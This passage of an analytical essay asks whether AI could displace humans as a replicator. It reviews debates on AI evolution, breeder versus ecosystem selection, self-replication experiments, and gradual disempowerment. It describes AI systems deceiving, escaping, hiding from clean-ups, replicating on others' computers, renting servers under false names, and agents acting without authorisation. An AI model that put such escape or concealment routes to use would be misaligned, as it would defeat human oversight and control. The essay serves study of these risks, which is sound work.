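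When a company trains a new model from scratch, the old weights have no descendants, even if the new model keeps the old name. But the training method continues, including the code, the data and the rules for what to reward. Researchers learn methods from papers, shared code and former colleagues, change them, and keep the changes that produce better models. On this view, methods are memes and models are their carriers, though people still do most of the copying and choosing.

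Chip and factory designs are also easy to copy as files. A finished chip is not a replicator, because a scratch on one chip doesn't appear on the next. A few companies decide which designs to manufacture, and a new design has no effect until people build and equip a factory that can make it.

Weights are probably the best candidate for the new replicator over months, and training methods over years. But neither contains everything needed to copy it. A cell's genome encodes the enzymes that copy it and the ribosomes that make those enzymes, whereas a file of weights does not produce the chips that run it. The model and its hardware therefore have separate lineages, which only people bring together.

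### Usefulness, copying and variation

People make AI because it is useful to them, but it need not help them pass on their genes. In Cairns-Smith's theory, selection would have kept an early organic molecule only if it helped the mineral organisms leave descendants. AI spreads when people pay for it or download it, whether or not they have more children as a result. Natural selection on humans therefore does little to limit the spread of AI.

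AI also meets the copying condition, because engineers and ordinary software copy weights every day. But a working copy needs a computer to run on, and the largest models need many specialised chips.

Variation is plentiful, and AI systems now produce some of it. In September 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the model Claude, said that Claude had led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. People supervised this work. The exact share is uncertain because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Even if Claude proposed every change to the next model, Anthropic's managers could still do the selecting, by deciding which changes to keep and which model to release.

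### Hendrycks's argument from competition

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that this kind of human choice will not last. He expects competition between companies and between countries to weaken safety measures, so that natural selection may become the dominant force in AI development. Because natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, he concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably pursue their own interests with little regard for humans.

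He illustrates the argument with a fictional story. Companies give AI agents more and more open-ended tasks because agents are cheaper than employees. After months without a mistake, the companies stop checking the agents' work. Some tell their agents "don't get caught breaking the law" while others say "don't break the law", and the first group does better because it has more options. Later, AI systems develop the next generation of AI, and the intentions of the original designers stop mattering. A careful company can't prevent this by building a well-behaved agent, because less scrupulous agents will outcompete it.

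The argument depends on the selection coefficient, which here measures how much faster agents that bend the law spread than agents that obey it. Suppose they spread 5 percent faster per month. They would go from 1 percent of all agents to 99 percent in about 184 months, or 15 years. With a 50 percent advantage, this would take a year and a half. But if fines and lost customers slowed their growth by 6 percentage points a month, the 5 percent advantage would become a 1 percent disadvantage, and their share would decline. Competition can therefore favour either kind of agent, depending on how much rule-breaking earns and how often it is caught, and a fictional story can't supply those numbers.

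Hendrycks also expects AI to evolve extremely fast. He says AI systems could change their own code hundreds or thousands of times an hour, and millions or billions of generations could pass in a human lifetime. However, a change counts as a generation of selection only if something tests the new version and copies it when it succeeds, so the slowest necessary test limits how fast selection works. For example, an agent can rewrite its instructions in a second, but it takes longer to find out whether the new version runs a better marketing campaign.

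### Boudry and Friederich's answer

In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich (2025) reply that selection by people has different results from selection in the wild. Both satisfy the usual minimal conditions for evolution by natural selection, which are variation, inheritance and differences in reproduction. Wolves and dogs both evolved, but breeders kept aggressive dogs from reproducing. So AI systems won't necessarily become selfish just because they evolve.

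Boudry and Friederich's test for domestication is who controls reproduction. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* gives house cats as an intermediate case, because people feed them but most of them choose their own mates. AI is more like dogs by this test, because companies, regulators and customers all want obedient and helpful systems, and developers discard the ones that aren't. Boudry and Friederich do agree with Hendrycks, however, that superintelligent AI systems could pose a grave danger if they "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision.

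Domestication doesn't guarantee that the result is good for people, since breeders may want something harmful, as when some selected dogs for aggression towards other animals. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry accepts that AI companies could do harm as tobacco companies did when they designed cigarettes to be as appealing and addictive as possible. He attributes such harm to human intentions rather than blind evolution.

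That answers Hendrycks only in part. When many people keep using a chatbot that flatters them, they breed flattering chatbots without any of them intending to. Boudry notes that much historical breeding was unconscious in this way, and still counts it as domestication. He is right that it differs from evolution in the wild, because people can notice the result and change what they buy. But they have to notice it first, and changing must not be too hard.

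### Breeder and ecosystem scenarios

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels took up the dispute in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). Szathmáry had earlier studied the growth laws that determine whether competing replicators coexist. According to the abstract in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*, "evolvable AI" means AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. The paper distinguishes breeder scenarios, in which humans set the standard of success and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which success in an open environment determines what multiplies.

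Boudry gives several of their examples. Since the 1960s, programmers have bred solutions to problems with genetic algorithms, which generate many candidates, keep those that score best and vary them again. This is a breeder scenario. Tierra is a simulated world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Its makers set no goal for them. Parasites evolve, then parasites of those parasites, along with deception and arms races. Tierra is therefore an ecosystem, though its makers keep it confined to a computer.

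Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think some current techniques are moving towards the ecosystem scenario. Their most striking example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which evolves agents that write code. It picks an agent from an archive, has a language model write a modified version, and tests that version before deciding whether to keep it. Since the agents write code, a better agent can also be better at producing its successors.

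Boudry replies that the Darwin Gödel Machine is still a form of selective breeding. It scores agents on two sets of programming tasks, both chosen by people. An agent that failed the tasks but was very good at hiding copies of itself would leave no descendants. This seems right about the experiment, but it would take little to change what the loop selects for. The same loop could run with a different test, such as how much money an agent earns or how long it stays online.

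The phrase "major transition" in the PNAS paper's title comes from Szathmáry's earlier work with John Maynard Smith. It covers large changes in how organisms store and pass on information, such as the change from RNA to DNA, the example used in Rob Brooks's Open Forum commentary *The evolution of AI*. A major transition isn't always a takeover. When single cells came together to form animals, their genes kept replicating inside the new bodies. In the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, Szathmáry warns of a takeover, saying that evolvable AI may "replace or at least dominate humans".

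### Can breeders keep control?

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry object that farm animals are a poor precedent for AI. Breeders selected cows for milk and sheep for wool, traits that had no bearing on whether people could control the animals. Developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, and people can control other animals because they have more of it. Each successful round of selection may therefore make the next generation of AI harder to control.

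Boudry offers chess computers as a counterexample. Programmers have selected them for playing strength for decades, and programs that easily beat any grandmaster are no harder to switch off than the older ones. In his view, a desire for dominance arises only if someone programs it or thousands of generations of blind selection produce it, however intelligent the system is.

The chess example is good evidence that a system can have ability without ambition. It is weaker evidence about control, because a chess program's skill is limited to the board. The program has no access to email and no information about its operators. Developers want agents to understand people, write software and act on computers, and an agent would need the same abilities to get around its controls. An agent could have these abilities without any desire to use them that way, but its makers could no longer rely on its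 being unable to do so.

The two sides also disagree about testing. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that developers can't fully understand what happens inside complex AI systems, so they will have to judge them by their behaviour, and that such tests can miss rare catastrophic failures. For example, a system that fails disastrously once in 10,000 uses has a 37 percent chance of passing 10,000 tests without a failure. If people then used it a million times a day, it would fail about 100 times a day.

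Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, accepts that this is a risk but points out that dog breeders also judged animals by their behaviour for thousands of years, knowing nothing about genes. However, a developer who misjudges a model may have millions of running copies with the same fault, whereas a breeder who misjudged a dog had one dangerous animal.

Deception is the other main point of disagreement. Müller and colleagues say that it can arise from training as well as from evolution, and that it gives AI systems leverage over people. Combined with the ability to act, it could help them gain other abilities, including replication. Boudry answers that language models only appear to deceive. They learned from human text, so they produce deceptive text where a person might deceive. A moth with false eyes on its wings doesn't know what it is doing either, but its genes spread because the disguise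 works, whereas a language model in use has no comparable stake in being believed.

Boudry also argues that selection currently works against deception, because developers retrain models that show it. But developers can only retrain against deception they detect. If two versions of a model behave equally badly, retraining removes the one that is easier to catch. This problem remains even if Boudry is right about motives, since a deceptive trait can persist under selection without any motive behind it.

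### Selection for escape

According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the PNAS paper also warns that any imperfect attempt to restrain AI systems that replicate outside human control will select most strongly for the ability to escape it. Antibiotics favour resistant bacteria in the same way.

Repeated clean-ups could quickly select for AI agents that are better at hiding. Suppose ten million copies of an agent are replicating on other people's computers, and ten of them have a heritable trait that helps them hide. A clean-up removes 99.9 percent of the ordinary copies but only half of the hidden ones, leaving about 10,000 ordinary copies and five hidden ones. If the survivors multiply back to ten million before each further clean-up, the hidden type makes up 20 percent of the remaining copies after the second clean-up and more than 99 percent after the third.

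Repeated clean-ups can produce AI systems that are better at hiding only if the survivors can multiply between rounds. If they can't, each round leaves fewer copies, however well some of them hide. This risk therefore doesn't arise when a company deletes a faulty model from its own servers. It is a strong reason to prevent AI systems from replicating on their own, since stopping them once they have started may be much harder.

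Boudry agrees that feral AI would be very hard to eliminate, and he finds it plausible that some will eventually escape by accident or be released deliberately. But he doesn't expect a catastrophe. Computer viruses and antivirus software have been in an arms race for decades without either side winning for good, and parasites seldom wipe out their hosts. He also expects obedient AI systems to help people hunt down the feral ones.

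The comparison with parasites is reassuring only while AI needs people, because a competitor that needs nothing from its victims can outlive them. Boudry mentions one exception to the pattern, the large animals that humans drove to extinction in the late Pleistocene. Humans hunted those animals but didn't depend on any one species. He thinks AI is different because feral AI would have to compete with domesticated AI. That argument depends on the domesticated systems being both capable and loyal.

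Feral AI would also start with the traits people had bred into it. A reader commenting on *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* points out that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them. Escaped AI systems might likewise remain fairly docile for a time, and how long would depend on how fast they evolved. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research says they could inherit acquired traits and improve by design, without waiting for random mutations. Brooks describes one way this might work, in which a language model predicts what function it needs to survive and then finds code that provides it, much as bacteria pick up resistance genes from other species.

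### Proposals for controlling reproduction

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want the reproduction of AI systems to stay under absolute and complete centralised human control, because they argue that imperfect control selects for escape. This standard is extremely hard to meet, since open-weight models are already on computers all over the world and no central body can recall them. Boudry thinks the many people who modify such models are more like thousands of separate dog breeders than like an ecosystem, and that their varied tastes make it less likely that one dangerous type will prevail. But variety gives no protection against a single user who wants an agent that spreads by itself.

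In July 2026 PNAS published Boudry's letter *Domesticated, not feral* and a reply from Müller and colleagues. Boudry argued that Müller and colleagues had overstated how close AI is to a dangerous form of evolution when they asked whether it was approaching a "Wuhan moment". He objected that the virus behind Covid-19 came from a lineage that had evolved in wild animals for hundreds of millions of years, while AI has always been under human control. Müller and colleagues replied that by the phrase they had meant that people knew how new diseases pass from animals to humans and could have regulated the routes better.

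They also invoked the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to delay measures against serious or irreversible damage. Boudry replied that precaution can also do harm, citing opposition to nuclear power, which prolonged the use of fossil fuels and caused tens of thousands of early deaths from air pollution. But he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents, so the practical disagreement is mostly about what to do with systems that people still control.

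Rana and Singh try to make the distinction between breeder and ecosystem scenarios measurable. They would examine the whole system around a model and ask, "Can this system become a lineage?" This means checking whether it can start new copies, whether its instructions, memories or code persist and are passed on, how these change, what pressures favour some versions over others, and what access the system has to the outside world. They would forbid agents from acquiring cloud computing on their own and require developers to keep records of descent for each part of an agent. The test is useful because a system's level of intelligence doesn't show whether it can reproduce.

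### What can AI do without people?

For an AI system, autonomy would require two abilities that are easy to confuse: copying itself onto another computer and keeping the computers working. Recent experiments concern only copying.

Müller and colleagues cite one experiment in which AI systems replicated themselves without being explicitly instructed to, and another in which language models used security flaws to break into computers and copy themselves there. They accept that this replication isn't yet a consequence of evolution, but say that it opens the way to the ecosystem scenario. The UK government's AI Security Institute has separately tested skills that self-replication requires, such as obtaining computing power and copying a model's weights. Models have improved at many of these skills in controlled settings, but the institute cautions that this doesn't show they could replicate under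 real conditions. A lineage outside controlled settings would have to buy or steal computing power and avoid detection in every generation.

Some AI agents acted outside their authorisation in 2026, such as the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. But acting without authorisation is not the same as reproducing, and these agents did not start a self-sustaining lineage by doing it.

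The second part of autonomy is much further off. As OUPblog puts it, AI exists only as information in hardware that humans build and maintain. People mine and refine the raw materials for chips, build and run the factories that make them, keep power stations and cooling systems working, and replace parts that fail. Robots do some of this work, but people install and repair the robots. AI is therefore far from passing Moravec's test, under which a takeover is complete once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves without help.

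Suppose, for illustration, that a tenth of all AI chips fail each year and people stop making new ones. Half would be gone in less than seven years, even if the electricity never failed. Without people to run it, the grid would fail much sooner. In the dependence model, AI's b (its growth without humans) is currently close to zero, however fast AI spreads while humans are present.

*Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* (2022) concludes that computers can't evolve to succeed humans unless they learn to replicate without any human intervention. This requirement is right if succeeding humans means surviving their extinction, but it is too strict for other outcomes. For example, DNA still needs RNA four billion years after it became the permanent genetic material of cells.

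An AI system could also depend on human labour without anyone's informed consent. Suppose an agent earned money online, rented servers under a false name and paid technicians who took it for an ordinary customer. Human work would keep it running, but nobody would have chosen to copy it. Such an agent would have escaped human selection without gaining autonomy. It could compete with people for electricity and computing power long before it could run without human labour.

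Redundancy is at least as distant, because human genes build human bodies and AI doesn't. Selection will keep maintaining most human genes as long as people have children in the usual way, even if machines do every job. AI can, however, replace human work, and it has already replaced some. People could lose their economic value, and much of their influence, without any AI system reproducing on its own.

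| Condition | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | Met | People make AI and pay for it because it is useful to them |
| Copying | Met | Engineers and ordinary software copy weights and code exactly |
| Heritable variation | Met | Copies keep the changes that come from fine-tuning, merging and rewritten code |
| Independent selection | Partly met | Competition has results that nobody chose, but people still decide which systems to copy |
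| Autonomy | Unmet | Models can copy themselves in tests, but people make the chips, supply the power and carry out repairs |
| Redundancy | Unmet | AI replaces some human work but does not do what human genes do |

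## What does the analogy imply about human disempowerment?

A newcomer's dependence protects the incumbent only until the newcomer can grow without it. This protection can end without any hostility. In thale cress, for example, the chloroplast gene *rps16* decayed once a nuclear gene had taken over its function.

The same inference about people has three premises. Companies, governments and other institutions treat people reasonably well partly because they need people's work and cooperation. AI comes to supply both more cheaply. And nothing else protects people as well as being needed did. If all three are true, people will lose influence even if no person or machine wants them to. (Redundancy here means only that institutions no longer need human work.)

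The third premise is the easiest to doubt. Small children and very old people do almost no paid work, yet families and laws protect them in most countries. But their protectors are mostly working adults, whom institutions need. No modern society has had to protect its people while needing almost none of them to work.

### Why institutions respond to people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, published in January 2025, Kulveit and colleagues reach nearly the same conclusion from economics and politics. They argue that AI could weaken both of the ways people influence large institutions. People control them explicitly by voting and choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on human labour and thought, so they can't stray too far from what people will tolerate.

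Companies pay wages because they need workers, and people spend those wages, which gives companies a reason to make what people want. If AI does the work, most people have less to spend, and companies produce for whoever still has money. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents this process as a flowchart that ends with people unable to afford basic needs. According to the paper, much of the protection would probably have to come later, from how society uses AI and provides for people, because the first step, more capable AI, looks beneficial.

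People may lose influence before they lose their jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, suggests that workers will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If these teams are cheaper but their work reflects human values less faithfully, the economy can move away from those values while people are still employed.

**Culture.** An idea that ruined its human carriers used to disappear with them, but AI can produce and pass on ideas without relying on human carriers. *Memetic Capture* (2026) calls culture the entry point for human disempowerment, because people's values shape how they govern the economy and the state. As evidence, it cites social media algorithms, which it says have radicalised politics and shifted elections. Researchers still disagree about how large those effects were, and disempowerment could equally begin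 with lost wages.

**The state.** Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army, which gives people some bargaining power. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would need its citizens less. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on the use of AI models, compares such a government to states that live on oil. It claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent much of their oil money on public services and jobs for citizens, while allowing them little say. These two countries suggest that people can lose influence over a government and still live comfortably. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has stayed both wealthy and democratic, which fits the paper's advice to pass the tax before governments lose their reason to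 care about their citizens.

Each loss makes the others harder to prevent. If voters try to protect wages by law, for example, companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of that profit on lobbying and advertising, and the resulting policies increase their profits further. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes short-sighted policy as another cause of disempowerment.

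In both the genetic takeover model and the account by Kulveit and colleagues, the incumbent is protected while others depend on it, and it can lose that protection without being attacked. But the account by Kulveit and colleagues doesn't require AI to copy itself. They describe competition among companies, states and ways of working, in which those that replace people grow at the expense of those that don't. People would still choose every AI system that gets copied, so this is closer to a breeder scenario in which the breeders weaken themselves through their choices. It could also begin long before AI is autonomous, since a government can stop needing most of its citizens while it still needs a few to repair its power stations.

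### Would ownership protect people?

In his critique *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson, who studies the risks of advanced AI, accepts that people will stop earning wages but points out that they will still own the machines. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems earn wages, governments can tax them. Davidson expects wealth to become extremely concentrated but sees no reason for humans as a group to lose it.

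Kulveit replied that property is only as safe as the state that enforces it. Davidson asked why this would matter more than it does today, since property already depends on the state. Another commenter answered that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, whereas a pensioner who loses his pension may starve. This is a good answer, because ownership would still protect people, but they would have nothing to fall back on if it failed.

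Kulveit also doubts that collecting income in someone's name gives that person control of it. Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from bodies that began collecting customs for the king in about the thirteenth century. Kings once decided what to collect and how to spend it, but now they have almost no say. Another reader objected that British kings did not lose power quietly. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I, and James II lost his throne when he tried to govern against Parliament. The example supports Kulveit's point about ownership, but it also suggests that people would notice a transfer of power on this scale and fight over it.

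In an interview, Wiblin asked Duvenaud why human ownership of AI wasn't a strong enough protection. Duvenaud thought trying to set up such protections was a great idea, but he pointed to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution, who owned the land and had the political connections yet mostly missed out on the new wealth. Many of those families stayed rich for generations, so their history is better evidence for a shrinking share of power than for destitution.

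Davidson similarly argues that AI may produce most culture, but people with money decide what to watch and read. Kulveit answers that culture also shapes what people want, so whoever produces it influences demand. He adds that anonymous accounts run by people with very little money can influence what a billionaire thinks. Davidson is right that buyers can refuse what they dislike, but this protects them less if what they have already watched and read shapes their dislikes.

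### Would aligned AI prevent it?

An AI system is aligned with someone if it reliably does what that person wants. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubted that disempowerment could happen if developers could align each system at little extra cost. Everyone who owned some capital could have an AI representative to invest it, warn of dangers and negotiate with other people's representatives. Owners who saved their income could then keep roughly their original share of the world's wealth. Duvenaud conceded that the paper had not directly addressed this objection. He accepted that alignment might be enough, but worried that competition would still push people into choices that harmed them all.

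Kulveit replied by asking whom the AI systems would be aligned with. A government's systems might serve the government as an institution, and officials could end up only approving decisions that the systems make. If the systems served the president personally, the country would be close to a dictatorship. Davidson asked why officials would not foresee the first outcome and change the systems' goals. They might do so if they agreed on what to change and still understood the systems well enough to change it.

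The objection works best for people who already have power. A faithful AI representative can protect the fortune of an owner with a million dollars to invest, but it has very little to bargain with if its owner has no savings. Davidson largely accepts this. He thinks the most convincing versions of the argument either rely on misaligned AI or leave a few humans in charge of everyone else. He guesses that all humans losing power despite solved alignment is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Even as a guess, this is a useful correction to the analogy with genes, because humans don't form a single incumbent, and some could gain from a change that made most others redundant.

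Davidson also made the best case he could for the other side. In it, AI systems don't seek power but are slightly misaligned, and people adopt them because they would otherwise fall behind rivals. Companies sell systems that flatter customers and play down long-term risks. People who worry about this deploy less AI, so they control less and less of the economy. He found the story more convincing than he had expected, though he still doubted that such large cultural changes would happen. He also thought millions of capable AI researchers would probably either fix a slight misalignment or turn out to be badly misaligned themselves.

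In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička instead criticises accounts like Kulveit and colleagues' for including the feedback that makes disempowerment worse but leaving out the feedback that would slow it, such as strikes, new political movements and public anger. Beliefs about AI can provoke such a reaction before the technology itself does, much as a rumour that a bank will fail can cause the failure by making depositors withdraw their money. Jedlička is right that a smooth decline without organised opposition would be historically unusual. But opposition can fail, and some of its usual methods, such as strikes, work only if the people using them are needed.

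*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, by contrast, cites Kulveit and colleagues with approval and also warns that dependence on AI could develop faster and be harder to reverse.

### What could become of humans?

If humans became redundant, they could die out, survive in a reduced role, or coexist with AI as equals.

Suppose machines can run mines, power stations and factories by themselves, and the companies using them bid for land. These companies outbid wheat farmers to build solar farms and data centres, so food gets more expensive every year. People who own no shares have fewer children, move to worse land and eventually can't afford to eat, even though nobody ordered any of this. Extinction becomes more likely if machines are autonomous, compete with people for the same land and energy, and no law reserves any of it for people.

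In the second case, a law might require every company to have a human director. She lives well, but she signs decisions drafted by AI systems that she can't follow. A commenter in *the risk of gradual disempowerment from ai* imagines people living like housecats among much more powerful beings that mostly take care of them. The commenter thinks even this would be hard to achieve, and that we could more easily end up extinct, like dodos. Both roles are less secure than RNA's, which persists because the ribosome can't work without it. The law could change, or the powerful beings could lose interest in looking after people. People would be safer in a reduced role if they still did something that machines could not.

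The third fate needs something to keep people and machines from competing. Scientific American's *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future* notes that bacteria didn't disappear when animals and plants evolved, because the newcomers mostly lived in new ways. Machines don't need oxygen or food, so they might mine the outer planets and leave the Earth to people. In one such future, people would govern the Earth under their own laws and trade with machine industries in space. This fits the theory of competing replicators, in which types that depend on different limited resources can coexist. But machines would begin on Earth, where they need electricity, metals and land. In Moravec's scenario, the machines in space also eventually want the Earth.

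### Bostrom on what competition could remove

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described two ways that even a flourishing civilisation descended from humans might lose most of what people value.

In the first, people have become software copies of human minds. A mind can use a specialised program to do its arithmetic, then others to plan, remember and make decisions. Minds that hand over more work to them are more productive and outcompete the rest. If the most efficient programs have no experiences, the process could end with an advanced economy in which nobody is conscious.

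In the second, the competitors may still be conscious, but they have given up most of what makes life enjoyable. Bostrom suggests that humour, art, dancing and play may have evolved partly because they advertised health and intelligence to mates and allies. Future beings might demonstrate their abilities with less effort, for instance by letting others inspect their software. Those who worked all the time would then outcompete those who took time to play.

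The first scenario resembles Cairns-Smith's rope, because a single lineage continues while its parts change one at a time. Each replacement could be voluntary and useful to whoever makes it. The scenario depends on the unproven assumption that the most efficient way to do mental work involves no experience. If experience helps with planning or learning, competition might preserve it.

Bostrom offers both scenarios as possibilities. He argues that if evolution moved in such a direction, the only remedy might be global coordination that changes what succeeds. A world government could, for example, tax activities that nobody values for their own sake and subsidise those that people do. Such a government would need enough power to stop anyone from escaping its rules, which would bring its own dangers.

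### How humans differ from RNA

Unlike RNA molecules, people can predict that their successor will make them redundant, dislike the prospect and act on it. They also own property, pass laws, choose what to build and train AI towards goals they have set. These advantages are good reasons to doubt that AI will displace humans as DNA displaced RNA. How much they help depends largely on how hard people have to compete with one another.

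Foresight doesn't help people if competition keeps them from acting on it. A company director may see that replacing her staff with AI will eventually harm everyone, including her, and still do it because her rivals will undercut her if she doesn't. An article in Scientific American describes the same problem with two hypothetical states run by AI. One focuses on its people's comfort, while the other spends less on its people and more on acquiring resources and improving its technology. The second becomes more powerful over time and might conquer the first.

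How quickly that happens depends on how much of its output a state spends on people. Suppose a state grows at 0.3 per year if it reinvests everything, and proportionally more slowly if it spends some of its output on people. If it spends 20 percent on them, it grows at 0.24, and a rival that spends nothing doubles in size relative to it about every 12 years. If it spends only 1 percent, the doubling takes about 230 years. A rich economy could keep its people comfortable for a very small part of its output, and the pressure to abandon them would then be weak. The pressure would be stronger if people wanted a fixed share of everything, or if the land they lived on were scarce.

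Competitors can also agree on limits. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) considers military AI, where agreement looks hardest. Military leaders may feel irresponsible if they keep slower human operators while their enemies use AI. The paper suggests that each country might insist that its enemies keep humans in control of their weapons, because human control helped prevent nuclear war in the past. Both sides would benefit from such an agreement, but each would have to check that the other was keeping it, and either side could easily fake having a human in the control room.

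*How to Count AIs* (2026) points out that people will still be able to vote and regulate AI, and that governments can redistribute the gains from automation. RNA had no comparable powers. But a vote only has an effect if officials, courts and police carry out the result, and so far they have all been people. If AI systems did these jobs, the effect would depend on whether they obeyed the law rather than whoever controlled them. Companies might also move to countries that relaxed their laws, as already happens with taxes.

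The last difference is that developers train AI towards goals that people choose, whereas no organism chose what DNA would do. Training may therefore preserve human interests even after people are no longer needed. But developers need customers, and customers may prefer a system that flatters them or wins business for them to one that gives unwelcome advice. Davidson doubts that this pressure is strong enough to remove honest AI altogether. He argues that systems have to be truthful when people can check their answers, and that this truthfulness may carry over to questions people can't check.

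Human choice therefore protects people best where they can agree to compete less, and gives much less protection to a single company or country that acts alone.

### Is a gradual replacement safer?

A slow replacement gives people time to learn and respond, so Davidson argues that much of the work on gradual disempowerment can wait. People could study a gradual decline as it happened, with better AI to help them, whereas it may be too late to stop a sudden seizure of power by the time it is obvious.

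He is right that time helps, but a gradual process may never produce a moment when stopping seems worth the cost. Suppose each year of automation raises people's income by 2 percent and lowers their influence by 3 percent. After 23 years, their income is up 58 percent and their influence has halved. In every one of those years, a politician who proposed stopping would be asking voters to give up a rise in income to keep a barely noticeable amount of influence.

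People could also pass the point of no return without noticing any change. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) represents human influence as a number between 0 and 1, and stresses that a low number means permanent disempowerment only if people have also permanently lost any realistic way to regain influence. They can lose the ability to recover before their influence falls. If a country's engineers have all forgotten how to run its power grid, its citizens may still vote freely, and discover the problem only when they try to switch the AI off. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes how this could happen under competition, as AI sets a pace that only more AI can match and people lose the skills they would need to take back control.

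However, gradual changes in technology could still cause sudden changes in society. Jedlička expects that the prospect of very advanced AI alone could set off a sudden social upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity". This upheaval might give people a clear moment to act, which a gradual decline would not. It could also lead to rushed decisions, or to one group seizing control of AI in the name of protecting everyone else.

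Abrupt replacement is still more dangerous than slow replacement if people have made no preparations, because they would have no chance to correct a mistake. The advantage of slow replacement depends on people deciding in advance what would make them act.

### Signs that people are becoming less necessary

Heavy use of AI is not in itself a warning sign, since people can depend on a tool and still control it. It is more informative to ask what would stop working if people withdrew their labour, money or consent. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of the economy, its unsupervised spending, its part in producing popular culture, and whether laws have become too complex for people to understand. Those measures and the dependence argument suggest several signs to watch for:

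- **Pay:** Wages make up a falling share of national income while output grows. This can have other causes, so it matters more if strikes also stop disrupting production.
- **Public revenue:** Governments raise most of their money from a few AI companies and little from people's earnings or spending.
- **Force:** Armies and police can carry out orders that human soldiers and officers would have refused.
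- **Skills:** Organisations can no longer train people to run essential systems or repair them without AI. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) warns that savings from replacing workers can hide this loss. Regular drills with the AI switched off would reveal it.
- **Decisions:** Elections and court rulings stop changing what AI systems do, or officials approve nearly everything the systems recommend.
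- **Culture:** AI systems produce most new ideas and are also the main audience for them, so human tastes no longer decide what spreads.
- **Physical upkeep:** Machines mine materials, make chips and repair power stations with less human labour each year. This would be the clearest sign of approaching autonomy, but people could lose much of their influence before it appeared.
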